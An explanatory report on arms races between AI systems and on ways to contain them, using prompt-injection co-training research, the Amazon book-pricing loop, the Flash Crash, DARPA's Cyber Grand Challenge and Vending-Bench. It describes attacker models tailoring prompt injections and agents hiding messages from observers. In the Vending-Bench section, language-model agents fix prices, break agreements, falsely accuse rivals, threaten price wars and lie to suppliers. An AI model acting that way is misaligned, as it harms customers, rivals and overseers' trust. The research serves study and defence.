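# Arms races between AI systems and how to contain them: limits on observation, randomised defences and escalation ladders

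## How AI systems can escalate against each other

In an AI–AI arms race, two or more AI systems raise their effort or capability in response to one another. The systems may be AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to choose and carry out actions towards a goal, or simpler programs that set prices or filter network traffic. Three kinds of defence are meant to slow or stop such a race. The first limits what rival systems can observe of each other. The second changes a defence at random or on a schedule, so that old observations become outdated. The third divides conflict into ordered steps with stopping points between them.

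The phrase "AI arms race" usually refers to the competition between companies or states to build the most capable AI, where moves such as a new data centre, a new model or an export ban take months or years. In an AI–AI arms race, the deployed systems themselves compete. The first kind of race can contribute to the second, since a state that fears falling behind may deploy its cyber agents with less testing. But a treaty that ended the competition between states would not stop two trading programs already reacting to each other's orders.

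### Two forms of the race

The slower form is co-adaptation, which runs over weeks or over successive rounds of training. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes a case that OpenAI set up deliberately. OpenAI trained one model to carry out prompt injections, attacks that plant instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email, and trained several other models at the same time to resist them. In each round, the attacker tried out ideas on a defender and then submitted one attack. The attacker was rewarded if the attack worked, and the defender was rewarded if it resisted and still finished its original task. Both models were then updated. In a controlled run, the attacker repeatedly found a strategy that worked, saw its success rate fall as the defender learned to resist, and moved on to a new strategy. The more elaborate attacks appeared only later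 in training, after cruder ones.

Biologists call this pattern Red Queen dynamics, after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) reproduced it in a sandbox using Core War, a 1984 game in which small programs share one computer's memory and try to crash each other. A language model wrote and revised the programs, and each new program had to beat all the earlier winners. Unlike Carroll's character, the programs made progress, with later winners doing better against human-written programs they had never faced. Programs that the model tuned against a single fixed opponent generalised poorly, each beating only about 28% of 294 human-written programs. Wallace and colleagues similarly found that when only the attacker trained, it became good at beating the defender it trained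 against and worse at beating others.

So two racers can both pull ahead of everyone outside the race even when neither gains on the other, which gives third parties a reason to care about it. But the Core War result depends on a design choice. Each new program had to face the whole history of its opponents, which keeps the race from cycling through the same strategies, and no one imposes that requirement on rivals outside an experiment.

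Co-adaptation is now a common training method in AI safety. *ACEA* (2026), a paper on testing attacking and defending models against each other, lists five recent systems that develop the two together. *Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution* (2026), a position paper, extends the idea to populations of agents on the web, with each side evolving in turn while the other stays fixed. In this kind of work, one developer controls both sides and can stop the contest, but rivals cannot count on anyone having that control.

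The faster form is escalation within one encounter, in which two programs respond to each other's latest move without any retraining, using the rules or the model they already have. For example, a program that guards a network might block an intruding program's address. The intruder switches to fifty new addresses, the guard cuts off whole regions, and ordinary users lose service before a person on either side has read an alert. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) recounts the best-known real case, the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when trading algorithms contributed to a fall that took about $1 trillion off the US stock market in 15 minutes. People have time to step in between rounds of co-adaptation but almost no time during a fast encounter, so any limit on it has to be in place beforehand.

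### The loop: observe, infer, respond, be observed

Both forms follow the same loop. A system observes a sign of what its rival has done, such as a blocked connection, a changed price or a refusal. It infers the rival's defences, abilities or plans from that sign, then responds. The rival observes the response and does the same.

In OpenAI's training runs, the attacking model sends a trial attack and often gets back a record of what the defender did with it. It uses these records to work out where that particular defender is weak, then rewrites the attack and tries again, while the defender trains on the outcome. When Wallace and colleagues trained an early attacker against nine fixed defenders, the attacks that worked on one did not always work on the others, which suggests that the model had tailored them. For the same number of queries, a model that could see each reply and revise its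 attack succeeded more often than one that made independent attempts.

People and states went through this loop long before computers, but AI makes it faster. Hammond and colleagues point out that living things adapt at the pace of natural selection and the spread of culture, whereas developers can update a model's parameters, rewrite the software around it or just give it new information to read. In *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) warn of a "flash war", in which automated attack and defence cut decision cycles to fractions of a second. They describe a scenario and give no recorded instance of it, but the market crash shows that the mechanism is possible.

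Copying intensifies escalation because a developer that has trained a model can run millions of instances, and each can probe a different part of a rival's defence. The copies also share weaknesses, so a trick that works on one may well work on the others. After a failed attack, a program can often change a few lines of code and try again, without the risk of prison that a burglar faces after tripping an alarm.

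All this leaves less time for human review. Competition pushes trading firms to use programs that act much faster than the people who oversee them, and the same pressure exists wherever the faster side wins. A short pause for review doesn't guarantee a good decision either. Hammond and colleagues recall that during the Iraq war in 2003, an automated US missile defence system shot down a British aircraft and killed both people on board. The operators had one minute to override the system and chose to trust it.

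### Some terms from game theory and security studies

An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each party, in which no party can gain by changing only its own strategy. A mixed strategy chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities.

A defender has two servers, A and B, and can guard only one each day. An attack on a guarded server fails. The defender loses 3 units if A is breached and 1 if B is breached, and the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. If the defender always guards A, the attacker notices, attacks B and gains 1 unit every day. Suppose the defender instead guards A with probability *p*. An attack on A then yields 3(1 − *p*) on average, and an attack on B yields *p*. These are equal when *p* = 3/4, so the attacker averages 0.75 units a day whichever server it attacks. If the attacker chooses A with probability 1/4, the defender can't reduce its average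 loss by changing *p* either, so the two strategies form an equilibrium.

The attacker gains nothing from knowing the defender's probabilities, but if it also knows each day's draw, it can always hit the open server. It then collects 1 unit on three days in four and 3 units on the fourth, an average of 1.5 units a day. The defender would lose less by never randomising, so a random defence depends on keeping the draw secret.

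Security planners use the same reasoning. In the models that Schroeder de Witt and colleagues review, the defender commits to a randomised plan first and the attacker picks its best reply. Researchers used one such model at Los Angeles International Airport. But systems that learn may never reach an equilibrium. Hammond and colleagues describe a learning rule that, under modest conditions, reliably finds the best policy for one agent acting alone, but can cycle when several agents use it on each other.

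In a security dilemma, steps one party takes for its own safety make the other less safe and provoke a response. If a state's defensive agent enters a neighbour's network to get early warning of attacks, the neighbour sees an intruder, so a race can start even when neither side is an aggressor.

The speed of the race depends partly on the offence–defence balance, which is how much defence it takes to offset a given amount of attack. The attacker often has the advantage because it needs to find only one gap, while the defender has to cover them all, but the balance can shift. In one exercise at OpenAI, success rates for the company's attacking model fell with each newer defender, to below 4% against GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had hardened using attacks from the same model. This is encouraging for defence, but OpenAI was testing its own product against an opponent it had also built.

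### Conflict without an aggressor

Hammond and colleagues classify the failures of interacting AI systems by the systems' goals. Miscoordination happens between agents with the same goal, and collusion is cooperation that people do not want, such as price-fixing. Conflict arises between agents whose goals differ but partly overlap. They define it broadly, as any outcome in such a setting where at least one party could be made better off without making another worse off. Examples include wars, lawsuits and overfishing.

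The two-server game doesn't meet this definition, because one side's gain is always the other's loss. An arms race usually does, because effort uses up resources. If both sides double their effort and their relative positions stay the same, both would have been better off without the increase.

AI agents that do exactly what their owners want can still come into conflict if the owners' interests diverge, and they may pursue those interests faster and on a larger scale than the owners could. There is some experimental evidence for this. In a benchmark that tested 15 language models on sharing a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution, even the most advanced kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. In such dilemmas, overuse by one agent often prompts the others to take more. Language models making decisions for nations in simulated crises also escalated when peaceful options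 were available.

A 2025 essay by Vincent Boulanin, Alexander Blanchard and Diego Lopes da Silva for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) gives the example of two states that deploy AI agents for offensive and defensive cybersecurity. The offensive agent learns that more complex and aggressive attacks get it further into the target network. The defensive agent learns that active defence, which can include striking back at an intruder's systems, protects its network better than passive defence. Each agent's new tactics make the other's more useful. Without human oversight and protocols for managing escalation, the three researchers warn, the result could be escalating cyberattacks with real-world consequences.

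The example is a thought experiment, and its outcome depends largely on the reward. Agents learn aggression in this way if their trainers reward them for breaches and for secure networks but don't penalise escalation. That seems a plausible mistake, since breaches are easier to count than diplomatic crises. The SIPRI essay also identifies a gap in testing. AI laboratories already use circuit breakers, rules that automatically pause an interaction when a measured quantity passes a limit, but they typically apply them to individual agents from one company. When the essay appeared, no framework required or enabled laboratories to test how their agents interacted with those of other laboratories.

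### Where the three defences act

An observation firebreak is a deliberate limit on what one AI system can learn about a rival's actions, defences or plans, meant to stop each from adapting to the other. It interrupts the cycle of adaptation at its first step, observation. A login page that answers "access denied" without giving a reason is a very small example. The practice is old, but the name is only a descriptive label with no settled literature behind it, and writers on cyber conflict already use "firebreak" for a threshold between kinds of conflict that the parties are reluctant to cross. Closing the obvious channel of observation may leave others open. Agents also interact by changing an environment they share, as Schroeder de Witt and colleagues stress, and they can hide information in messages that look harmless even to someone who reads them all.

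A moving-target defence lets a rival observe a system but changes the system at random or on a schedule, so that what the rival has learned stops being true. The term is well established in computer security, where defenders rotate network addresses or shuffle the layout of a program's memory. How well this works depends on how quickly the system changes compared with how quickly the rival can act. Changing an address every hour defeats a rival that needs a day to exploit what it has seen, but does little against one that needs a minute.

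An escalation ladder is an ordered list of steps from mild to extreme conflict, used to describe, measure or limit escalation. With AI systems, it applies to how each system responds to the others. The idea comes from Cold War nuclear strategy, where it is well established, but its application to AI agents is much newer. A circuit breaker is a cruder way to control the same responses. Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators could require interacting systems to pause, or return to earlier strategies, when their behaviour passes set thresholds.

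A defender can limit what a rival observes by making its replies less precise, or randomise its defences by rotating its addresses, without anyone's consent. But an escalation ladder restrains a conflict only if both sides recognise its steps, or if whoever runs the venue can enforce them.

### Does observation feed a race or calm it?

The case for firebreaks depends on the claim that observation drives the arms race. OpenAI's experiments support this claim, as do other cases in which agents became more capable by exploiting each other's weaknesses.

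Research on bargaining suggests the opposite. Parties that are unsure of each other's strength and aims must weigh the gain from demanding more against the risk of refusal, and sometimes both demand too much and end up in a damaging fight that neither wanted. For this reason, Hammond and colleagues treat private information as a main source of conflict. They do not expect more capable AI to remove it by default, because the parties have a motive to keep their secrets. They see some promise in a remedy available only to software, in which agents could read each other's code or simulate each other before they negotiate. In theory this builds trust, but it had yet to find practical applications when they wrote.

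Much of the disagreement depends on how far the parties' interests overlap. In the two-server game, anything the attacker learns about the day's draw harms the defender, with no offsetting benefit. If two states would both rather avoid a fight, proof that neither is preparing one could be worth more than the secrets it reveals, at least if each can also credibly commit not to attack later. The hard cases arise when the same disclosure both reassures a rival and helps it attack. For example, a state that opens its cyber agent's code to a rival to prove that the agent only defends also shows the rival where to look for vulnerabilities.

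## Pricing bots and trading algorithms: runaway loops and automatic pauses

Sellers on an online marketplace can check each other's prices at any time, and many use programs to adjust their own in response. In April 2011, two such programs drove the price of a book about flies to almost $24 million. In *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Michael Eisen describes how a researcher in his laboratory wanted to buy a spare copy of Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic of developmental biology. Amazon listed 15 used copies, the cheapest at $35.54, and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. Eisen kept reloading the page and worked out the rule that set the price of each new copy.

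Once a day, the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Each rule makes some sense on its own. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to undercut bordeebook slightly. Eisen guesses that bordeebook had no copy, relied on its better customer ratings to win an order, and needed a margin because it would then have to buy the book from someone else.

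### Why the price ran away

Suppose bordeebook charges *P*. Profnath then charges 0.9983*P*, and bordeebook raises its price to 1.270589 × 0.9983*P*, or about 1.268*P*. Each full round adds about 27%, so the price doubles roughly every three days. Eisen's figures fit this closely. He saw bordeebook at $3,536,675.57 on the second day, and eight more rounds lead to the peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April.

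The price grows without limit if the product of the two multipliers is above 1, and shrinks towards zero if it is below 1. Profnath's 0.17% discount could offset a markup of at most about 0.17%. If both sellers had undercut each other by 0.17%, the price would have halved in about 200 rounds. Neither seller could have found the fault by inspecting only its own program, because it came from how the two programs interacted.

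The climb ended when somebody noticed it, and The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) credits profnath. On 19 April, profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97. That is again 1.27059 times profnath's price, so bordeebook's rule was evidently still running. If profnath had also gone back to its old rule, their prices would have passed the old peak after 51 more rounds.

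A price cap in either seller's program would have stopped the climb. If bordeebook's program had a cap of $200, profnath's price would have settled at $199.66 and neither price would have risen further. Someone has to choose a sensible cap, but that was easy here because the same page listed 15 used copies, whose prices showed roughly what the book was worth.

A delay would only have slowed the climb. With one round a week instead of one a day, the price would have taken almost a year to rise from $134.97 to the peak. The extra time helps if somebody checks the prices, but these two sellers left prices in the millions up for more than a week.

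Hiding just one seller's price from the other would have broken the loop. Without access to profnath's price, bordeebook's program could not have raised its own in response, even though profnath's program would still have set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Amazon could hardly have arranged this, since shoppers need to see prices and a seller can always visit the page as a shopper. Hiding prices would also have ended undercutting, which is how competition helps buyers.

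Randomising the markup would not have stopped the prices from rising. If bordeebook had drawn its markup afresh each day from anywhere between 20% and 35%, the product of the two sellers' multipliers would still have exceeded 1 every time. Eisen also noticed that outsiders could predict both prices to the fifth digit and look for ways to exploit them, and random markups would have dealt with that problem.

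### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Nobody had to pay the book's price, which rose over days, but the loop in the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 ran in seconds and involved real money. US share indices that were already down for the day fell another 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The commissions themselves expressed no view on it. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) includes a long edited summary of the account.

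The trouble began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index that trades only electronically. Investors were nervous about European government debt, and the buy orders waiting in the E-mini market had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it held. It used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time, and the sale took about 20 minutes. When the company had sold as many contracts before, it had entered some orders by hand and used programs that took account of price and time, and the sale had taken more than five hours.

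The first buyers were probably high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very fast and avoid holding much for long. They built up about 3,300 contracts and then, between 2:41 and 2:44, sold about 2,000 of them. Over the same minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, with most of their purchases and sales offsetting each other. The fund's program responded to the higher volume by selling faster.

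The program was caught in a feedback loop because it sold more as volume rose, on the assumption that the market could absorb more, but much of the volume came from other programs passing the same contracts around. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Under the 9% rule, those trades alone required the program to sell roughly 2,400 more contracts in the next minute, although they had added almost no demand. Waiting buy orders fell to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price fell 1.7% in about 15 seconds.

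At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), which runs the E-mini market, stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to climb. The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51. It had sold only about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, so it sold more than half of its order while the price was rising. The price recovered because buyers had returned, even though the fund was still selling.

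### How much blame the algorithms deserve

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied every regular E-mini trade during the daytime session on 6 May and the three days before it, across more than 15,000 accounts. They identified traders who bought and sold all day while keeping their holdings small, and classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders. These 16 accounted for about 34% of the volume on the three earlier days and just under 29% on the day of the crash.

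The study found that these traders behaved no differently once prices were collapsing. Their holdings tended to rise and fall with the price from second to second, and this relationship was the same during the crash as before. The pattern changed among the slower intermediaries. All the intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts net, so they could not absorb an order for 75,000.

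Kirilenko and colleagues softened their conclusions over time. In their 2011 draft, they concluded that high-frequency traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse. In the 2014 draft, they wrote that these traders had contributed to it by demanding immediate trades ahead of everyone else. In the abstract of the journal version, they report only that the high-frequency traders' trading pattern did not change. This caution is reasonable because prices and holdings influence each other, so a correlation between them can't show which moved first. The data also include completed trades but not cancelled orders.

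Analysts also disagree about the fund's order. Nanex, a market data firm, argued that the fund never submitted orders priced to execute at once, which would make it a more passive seller than the official account implies. The economists Menkveld and Yueshen, cited by Kirilenko and colleagues, found that half of its sell orders were market orders, which do execute at once. Other sellers may also have contributed. According to the official totals, investors selling to reduce their positions sold more than 80,000 contracts on balance between 2:32 and 2:45, and the fund accounted for less than half of that. But investors on the other side bought only about 50,000, and the fund's 35,000 contracts were enough to account for the difference.

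Most likely, the fund's order was large enough to start the fall in an already thin market, and the fast programs accelerated it by trading as they did every day. If so, a regulator watching for misbehaving programs would not have found any to stop.

### What a pause can break

The CME's safeguard acts before trades happen, by checking for cascades of stop orders. These are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a given level, and they can set each other off. If a cascade would move the E-mini more than six index points, or about 0.6% at that day's prices, the exchange stops matching buyers with sellers. Kirilenko and colleagues explain that traders can still send, change and cancel orders during the pause. The market then reopens with the same kind of auction that starts each trading day.

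This kind of circuit breaker interrupts a runaway loop by blocking the trades that the programs react to. For five seconds the fund's program had no new volume to respond to, and the high-frequency traders could not pass contracts to one another. Orders from slower buyers had time to collect, and the auction could match them together. Five seconds is hardly enough time for a person to make a careful decision, so the pause probably helped more by letting orders collect than by giving people time to think.

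The timing is striking, but a single event can't show whether the pause brought in the buyers. The low price alone may have attracted them.

The disruption was worse in individual shares, partly because of pauses. Many trading firms had set their own systems to pause when prices moved too far. Each firm then had to decide whether the data were wrong, whether its positions were safe and whether there had been a catastrophe it hadn't heard about. Some resumed trading at less generous prices, and a significant number withdrew altogether. When there was no real buyer for an ordinary investor's order to sell at the market price, the order could execute against a stub quote, a placeholder price that a dealer posts to meet a formal duty to quote and never expects to use. Some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000.

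When firms pause trading one at a time, each protects itself but leaves fewer buyers and sellers for the rest. A pause across the whole market avoids this because everyone stops at once. The SEC took this approach in a pilot scheme that began in June 2010. If a share's price moved 10% within five minutes, trading in it stopped for five minutes across all US markets. The staffs also considered forbidding only trades outside a price band, which is closer to the cap in the Amazon example.

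### The rush before a limit

An announced limit can also cause the fall it is meant to stop. Suppose an exchange closes for the day if a share falls from 100 to 93, and the price is now 94. An investor who has a bill to pay tonight expects the price to recover to 95 by the afternoon and would like to wait. But if the exchange closes first, she will have to borrow overnight and sell tomorrow, which would cost her 3 a share. If *q* is the chance of a closure, waiting is worth 95 − 3*q* on average and selling now is worth 94, so she sells if she thinks *q* is above one in three. Her sale moves the price closer to 93, which raises *q* for the next investor, who may then sell too.

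Without the limit, the trader would have waited. She would also have waited if the exchange paused for only five seconds, because such a short delay would do her almost no harm even if she were certain it was coming. A longer pause therefore increases the danger of a rush, but it also gives people more time to think, which is the main reason to have a long one.

The rush is hard to measure in real markets because bad news both frightens investors and brings the limit nearer. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, a paper by the MIT Sloan economist Chen and his co-authors, compares prices and trading in a model market with and without a circuit breaker, according to an MIT Sloan article. This isolates the breaker's effect, though only for investors who behave as the model assumes. Chen also questioned whether US markets had needed to pause so often during a major fundamental shock, meaning a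 change in what companies are worth. A pause can interrupt programs that are reacting to each other, but it can't make bad news go away, and a rule based only on the size of a price move triggers a pause in both cases.

If the price limit that triggers a pause were secret or random, traders would find it harder to rush to trade before the market reached it, but everyone would also be less sure of the rules. After the Flash Crash, many firms told regulators that they had not known which trades the exchanges would cancel. The regulators' staffs concluded that such uncertainty can make firms less willing to trade, which is harmful in a falling market.

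### When the sellers are language models

The programs in these cases followed fixed rules. Language models can also write to their rivals, make agreements and break them. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, studies this in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which several models each run a vending machine in the same place for a year. The model with the most money at the end wins.

In a July 2026 round, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 competed against each other. According to Inc. Russia, their machines stood close together on a busy tourist street in San Francisco. The models knew they were writing to other AIs, but human pseudonyms hid which model was which. They could send complaints to management, which accepted them but never acted on them.

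GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks below $2.15 a bottle, against a wholesale cost of $1.50. Once the others had agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and the next day Opus 5 matched Sol's price. Sol then asked the management to fine or disqualify Opus 5 for breaking the agreement, although Sol had broken it first. Over six games, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Opus 5 also offered its rivals wholesale discounts if they kept to the retail prices it wanted, and threatened a price war if they refused. The Japanese site TechFeed reports final balances of about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3.

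Because the sellers could see each other's prices, Sol could undercut by exactly one cent, much as profnath had done, and Opus 5 could detect the cheating and respond within a day. A price-fixing agreement depends on that kind of detection, so hiding the sellers' prices from each other would have made the cartel harder to enforce as well as making precise undercutting harder. Unlike the Amazon sellers' price increases, this race had a natural limit, because every sale below the wholesale cost loses money. Cutting one cent at a time, the sellers would reach that cost from $2.15 in 65 steps.

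Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports on a second round in September 2026, in which those three models played four games and none of them colluded. Opus 5 had proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its games, but Opus 5.5 considered collusion about 30 times and rejected it each time. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games and averaged $10,530, against $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for xAI's Grok 4.7. However, all three models lied to suppliers.

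The two rounds involved different models and only ten games in total, so they can't show that honest competition earns more than a cartel. The models in the July round also knew they were in a simulation, and the researchers regarded the results as individual observations rather than a firm basis for comparing models. The change does suggest that a tendency to collude depends on the model and can disappear from one version to the next. A marketplace operator can't count on that, because the sellers choose the models.

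### What markets have that other conflicts may lack

The E-mini trades on a single electronic platform, so one safeguard could stop every trader at once. Shares trade on many venues, so the new circuit breakers required the SEC, the exchanges and FINRA, the industry's own regulator, to agree on a common rule. They could do so because each already had authority over the firms involved. In Vending-Bench Arena, the management never intervened, which left the models to punish one another.

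Exchanges and regulators can also cancel bad trades afterwards. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. on the day of the Flash Crash, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. The exchanges and FINRA met after the close and cancelled all of them. An investor who had sold at 50% below the 2:40 price got nothing back, but the cancellations meant that the pause did not have to come in time to prevent every bad trade.

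When two AI agents fight over a computer network, the attacker and the defender may be in different countries and answer to no common authority, and nobody can reverse the theft of a file or the failure of a hospital's systems. The circuit breakers that researchers propose for networks of AI agents therefore need someone who can halt both sides. A company that hosts all the agents on its own platform could do this. A defender acting alone can pause only its own program, which would leave the network unguarded if the attacker kept running.

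## The 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge: autonomous hacking machines that could see each other's patches

On 4 August 2016, seven computer systems in Las Vegas spent just over nine hours attacking each other's software and repairing their own, with no human help. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, ran the contest, called the Cyber Grand Challenge. Unlike attackers and defenders on real networks, these systems had a referee. DARPA set rules for how often they could attack and let them observe a great deal, including each other's repairs. If observation alone were enough to drive an arms race, this contest should have produced one.

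The systems, which were not language models, found flaws mainly by fuzzing (running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs until one makes it crash) and symbolic execution (working out mathematically what input would reach a given part of the program). *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026) describes such systems as rigid, highly engineered pipelines.

### The rules and the result

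DARPA supplied 82 sets of small programs, written for the contest with deliberate flaws, and each system ran its own copies. About 15 sets were in use at a time. Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, an archive of the contest, records 96 rounds, an average of just under six minutes each. Some accounts give 95, probably because the numbering started at round 0.

In any round, a system could submit an exploit, which uses a flaw in a program to take control of it or steal data from it. It could also submit a patch (a repaired version of its own program) or a filter to block suspicious traffic. The organisers ran all the exploits and installed all the patches themselves.

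Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, explain the scoring, which they helped to design. For each set of programs in each round, a system's score was:

100 × availability × security × evaluation

Availability ranged from 0 to 1, depending on how well and how fast the program still worked. Security was 2 if no rival broke the program in that round and 1 if any did. Evaluation was 1 plus the fraction of the six rivals that the system's own exploit broke. A system that did nothing therefore scored 200 for a program if no rival broke it and 100 if any did. The maximum was 400. Installing a patch took the program offline for one round, in which it scored 0.

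Mayhem, built by the company ForAllSecure, won with 270,042 points. Xandra, from the team TECHx, came second with 262,036, and Mechanical Phish, built by researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, came third with 254,452.

### What the systems could see

*Cyber Grand Shellphish* (2017), by Santa Barbara's Team Shellphish, lists the information available to each system. A system could download every rival's patched programs and filter rules. It could record most of the traffic sent to its own programs, including all the exploits, and see when those programs crashed. It also received the results of its own attacks and everyone's total score for each round.

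A patch reveals the flaw it repairs, because a rival can compare the old program with the new one. A rival that had missed the flaw can then write an exploit and use it on anyone who has not yet patched. An exploit reveals even more, because a victim that records it can change its target and send it back. In the Cyber Grand Challenge, the copy had a good chance of working because every team had started with the same programs.

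DARPA made the patches public to stop teams from relying on superficial changes. In the qualifying round a year earlier, the organisers had tested each patch against exploits written for the original program, and nobody could adapt an exploit to the patch. Team Shellphish had a tool that moved a program's data around in memory without repairing the flaw, and found that such tricks were extremely effective. In the final, a rival could download the rearranged program and adjust its exploit to match.

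Hiding the patches had therefore protected weak defences as well as good ones. That was a drawback for DARPA, which wanted machines that could properly repair software, but a weak defence that nobody can study may be enough for a defender who only needs short-term protection.

### Patch, attack or hold back

The leaks make it hard to decide what to do with a newly found flaw. The following figures are invented and much simpler than the contest's scoring.

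With four rounds left, a system finds a flaw in a program that its only rival also runs. The system gains 1 point for each round in which it breaks the rival's copy and loses 4 points for each round in which the rival breaks the system's copy. If the system patches its copy, it loses 3 points for lost service and is then completely protected, but the rival studies the patch and immediately repairs its own copy.

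If the rival gets a working exploit after the first round, it attacks in the remaining three, and the system loses 12 points. Let *f* be the chance that the rival finds the flaw unaided, and *c* the chance that it gets an exploit if the system attacks first. Because the rival may copy the attack, *c* is at least as large as *f*. Attacking in every round then scores 4 − 12*c* on average, holding the flaw back scores −12*f*, and patching scores −3.

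| Choice | Poor copier (*c* = 0.2, *f* = 0.1) | Good copier (*c* = 0.8, *f* = 0.1) | Good copier that also finds flaws (*c* = 0.8, *f* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack now | **1.6** | −5.6 | −5.6 |
| Hold back | −1.2 | **−1.2** | −6 |
| Patch now | −3 | −3 | **−3** |

Each of the three choices is best in one of these cases. If the rival could not see the attack traffic, *c* would fall to *f*, and attacking would always be worth 4 points more than holding back. So hiding attacks from their victims can remove a reason to hold back.

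A middle option is to attack once and then patch before the copied exploit arrives. With these figures, it is worth 1 − 3 = −2, however good the rival is at copying.

### Copying, traps and sabotage

Team Shellphish found only one reason to hold back an exploit, which was that a victim might steal it. They had no reliable way to tell whether a rival already had one, so they chose what they called "Total War" and attacked as early and as often as they could. Their system, Mechanical Phish, analysed network traffic in only the first 15 rounds because a bug overloaded the component that collected it.

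The scoring also gave systems no reason to hold back, because it didn't penalise failed attacks. A system could attack each rival's program up to ten times a round, and a few sent generic exploits whenever they had nothing better. One of them guessed at the secret data it was supposed to steal, and once guessed correctly. Price and colleagues point out that such attacks used up the victim's resources and could hide a real exploit among the useless ones.

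The teams knew that rivals could download their patches, and some set traps in them. One team added an easily found flaw to most of its patched programs. Common analysis tools could reach the flaw, but exploits could not reach it on the contest's hardware, so several rivals wasted attacks on it. Defenders now set similar traps for AI hacking agents.

Several teams also hid back doors in their patches so that they could break into any rival that installed a copy, but no rival installed one. Such a back door deters copying only if rivals suspect it is there, and before the final some teams had openly worried about others reusing their patches.

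Mechanical Phish's designers thought rivals' patches were too dangerous to study closely, because a patch could contain code that crashed or slowed the tools used to examine it. They ran their heavier analysis only on the original programs and knew of no team that did otherwise. But some systems must have examined rivals' patches at least closely enough to find the fake flaw, because they wasted attacks on it.

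Price and colleagues found no evidence that any system exploited a flaw that a rival's patch had introduced by accident. They also mentioned no case of a system sending a stolen exploit back, but they were studying the scoring and did not publish a count of attacks by origin.

One team found a new form of attack. After its exploit had scored, it trapped the victim's program in an endless loop. The loop used up processor time that the victim's other programs needed, which could lower their availability scores too. The organisers had limited the number of attacks to stop systems from flooding each other with traffic, but the limit did not cover this attack. The organisers never measured how much damage it did.

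### Why the fighting stayed limited

Rivals broke only 20 of the 82 sets of programs during the final. The blog post *the only winning move* (fuzyll, 2016) analyses DARPA's data, and its figures can be used to calculate how many sets at least one system broke in each round. The number peaked at seven out of 15 in round 23, fell to zero in rounds 38 and 39, and stayed between one and four after that. Programs kept entering and leaving the contest, so the fall may partly be because the later ones were harder to break. Still, the figures show no sign of the steady growth in attacks that an arms race would produce.

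The systems often could not turn a flaw into an attack. Mechanical Phish found exploitable crashes in more than 40 programs but produced only 15 exploits, partly because of bugs in its own software. Mayhem broke ten sets of programs in the first 49 rounds but only one more after that, because it was offline for most of the second half.

Patching also lost teams points because it took a program offline for a round. If no rival was breaking the program, the team lost 200 points, while a working patch saved only 100 points for each later round in which a rival would otherwise have broken it. Patching in advance was therefore worthwhile only if it prevented more than two such rounds. If a rival was already breaking the program, the team lost only 100 points for the round offline, so a patch that prevented two more attacks was worthwhile.

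Mechanical Phish patched nearly every program once, because its designers expected rivals to break about 70% of them. Rivals broke fewer of its programs than any other team's. But it lost about 17,000 points to patching downtime, more than the 15,590 that separated it from first place. It also had to withdraw 17 patches that had broken a program or slowed it too much.

Team Shellphish later recalculated their score as if they had attacked the same way but never patched. They assumed that once an exploit had worked on anyone, it would have hit them in every remaining round in which the program was in play. Even so, their score rose to 267,065, enough for second place. They also concluded that they would have won the contest if they had patched straight after each of their own attacks.

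By fuzyll's calculation, a system that did nothing would have come third with 258,500 points. This may be too high, because some exploits that failed against patched programs might have worked against an idle system. But Mayhem's scores provide some support for it. In every round from 71 to 94, Mayhem scored exactly what was calculated for an idle system, and it still won because of its early lead.

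The teams could see their rivals' patches in full, but DARPA didn't tell them exactly how it would measure a patch's effect on performance, because it wanted to keep them from designing for the test. Some teams misjudged the measurements as a result, and most avoided network filters because they could not estimate the penalty. Price and colleagues concluded that the organisers should have explained the measurements.

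### A game model of the contest

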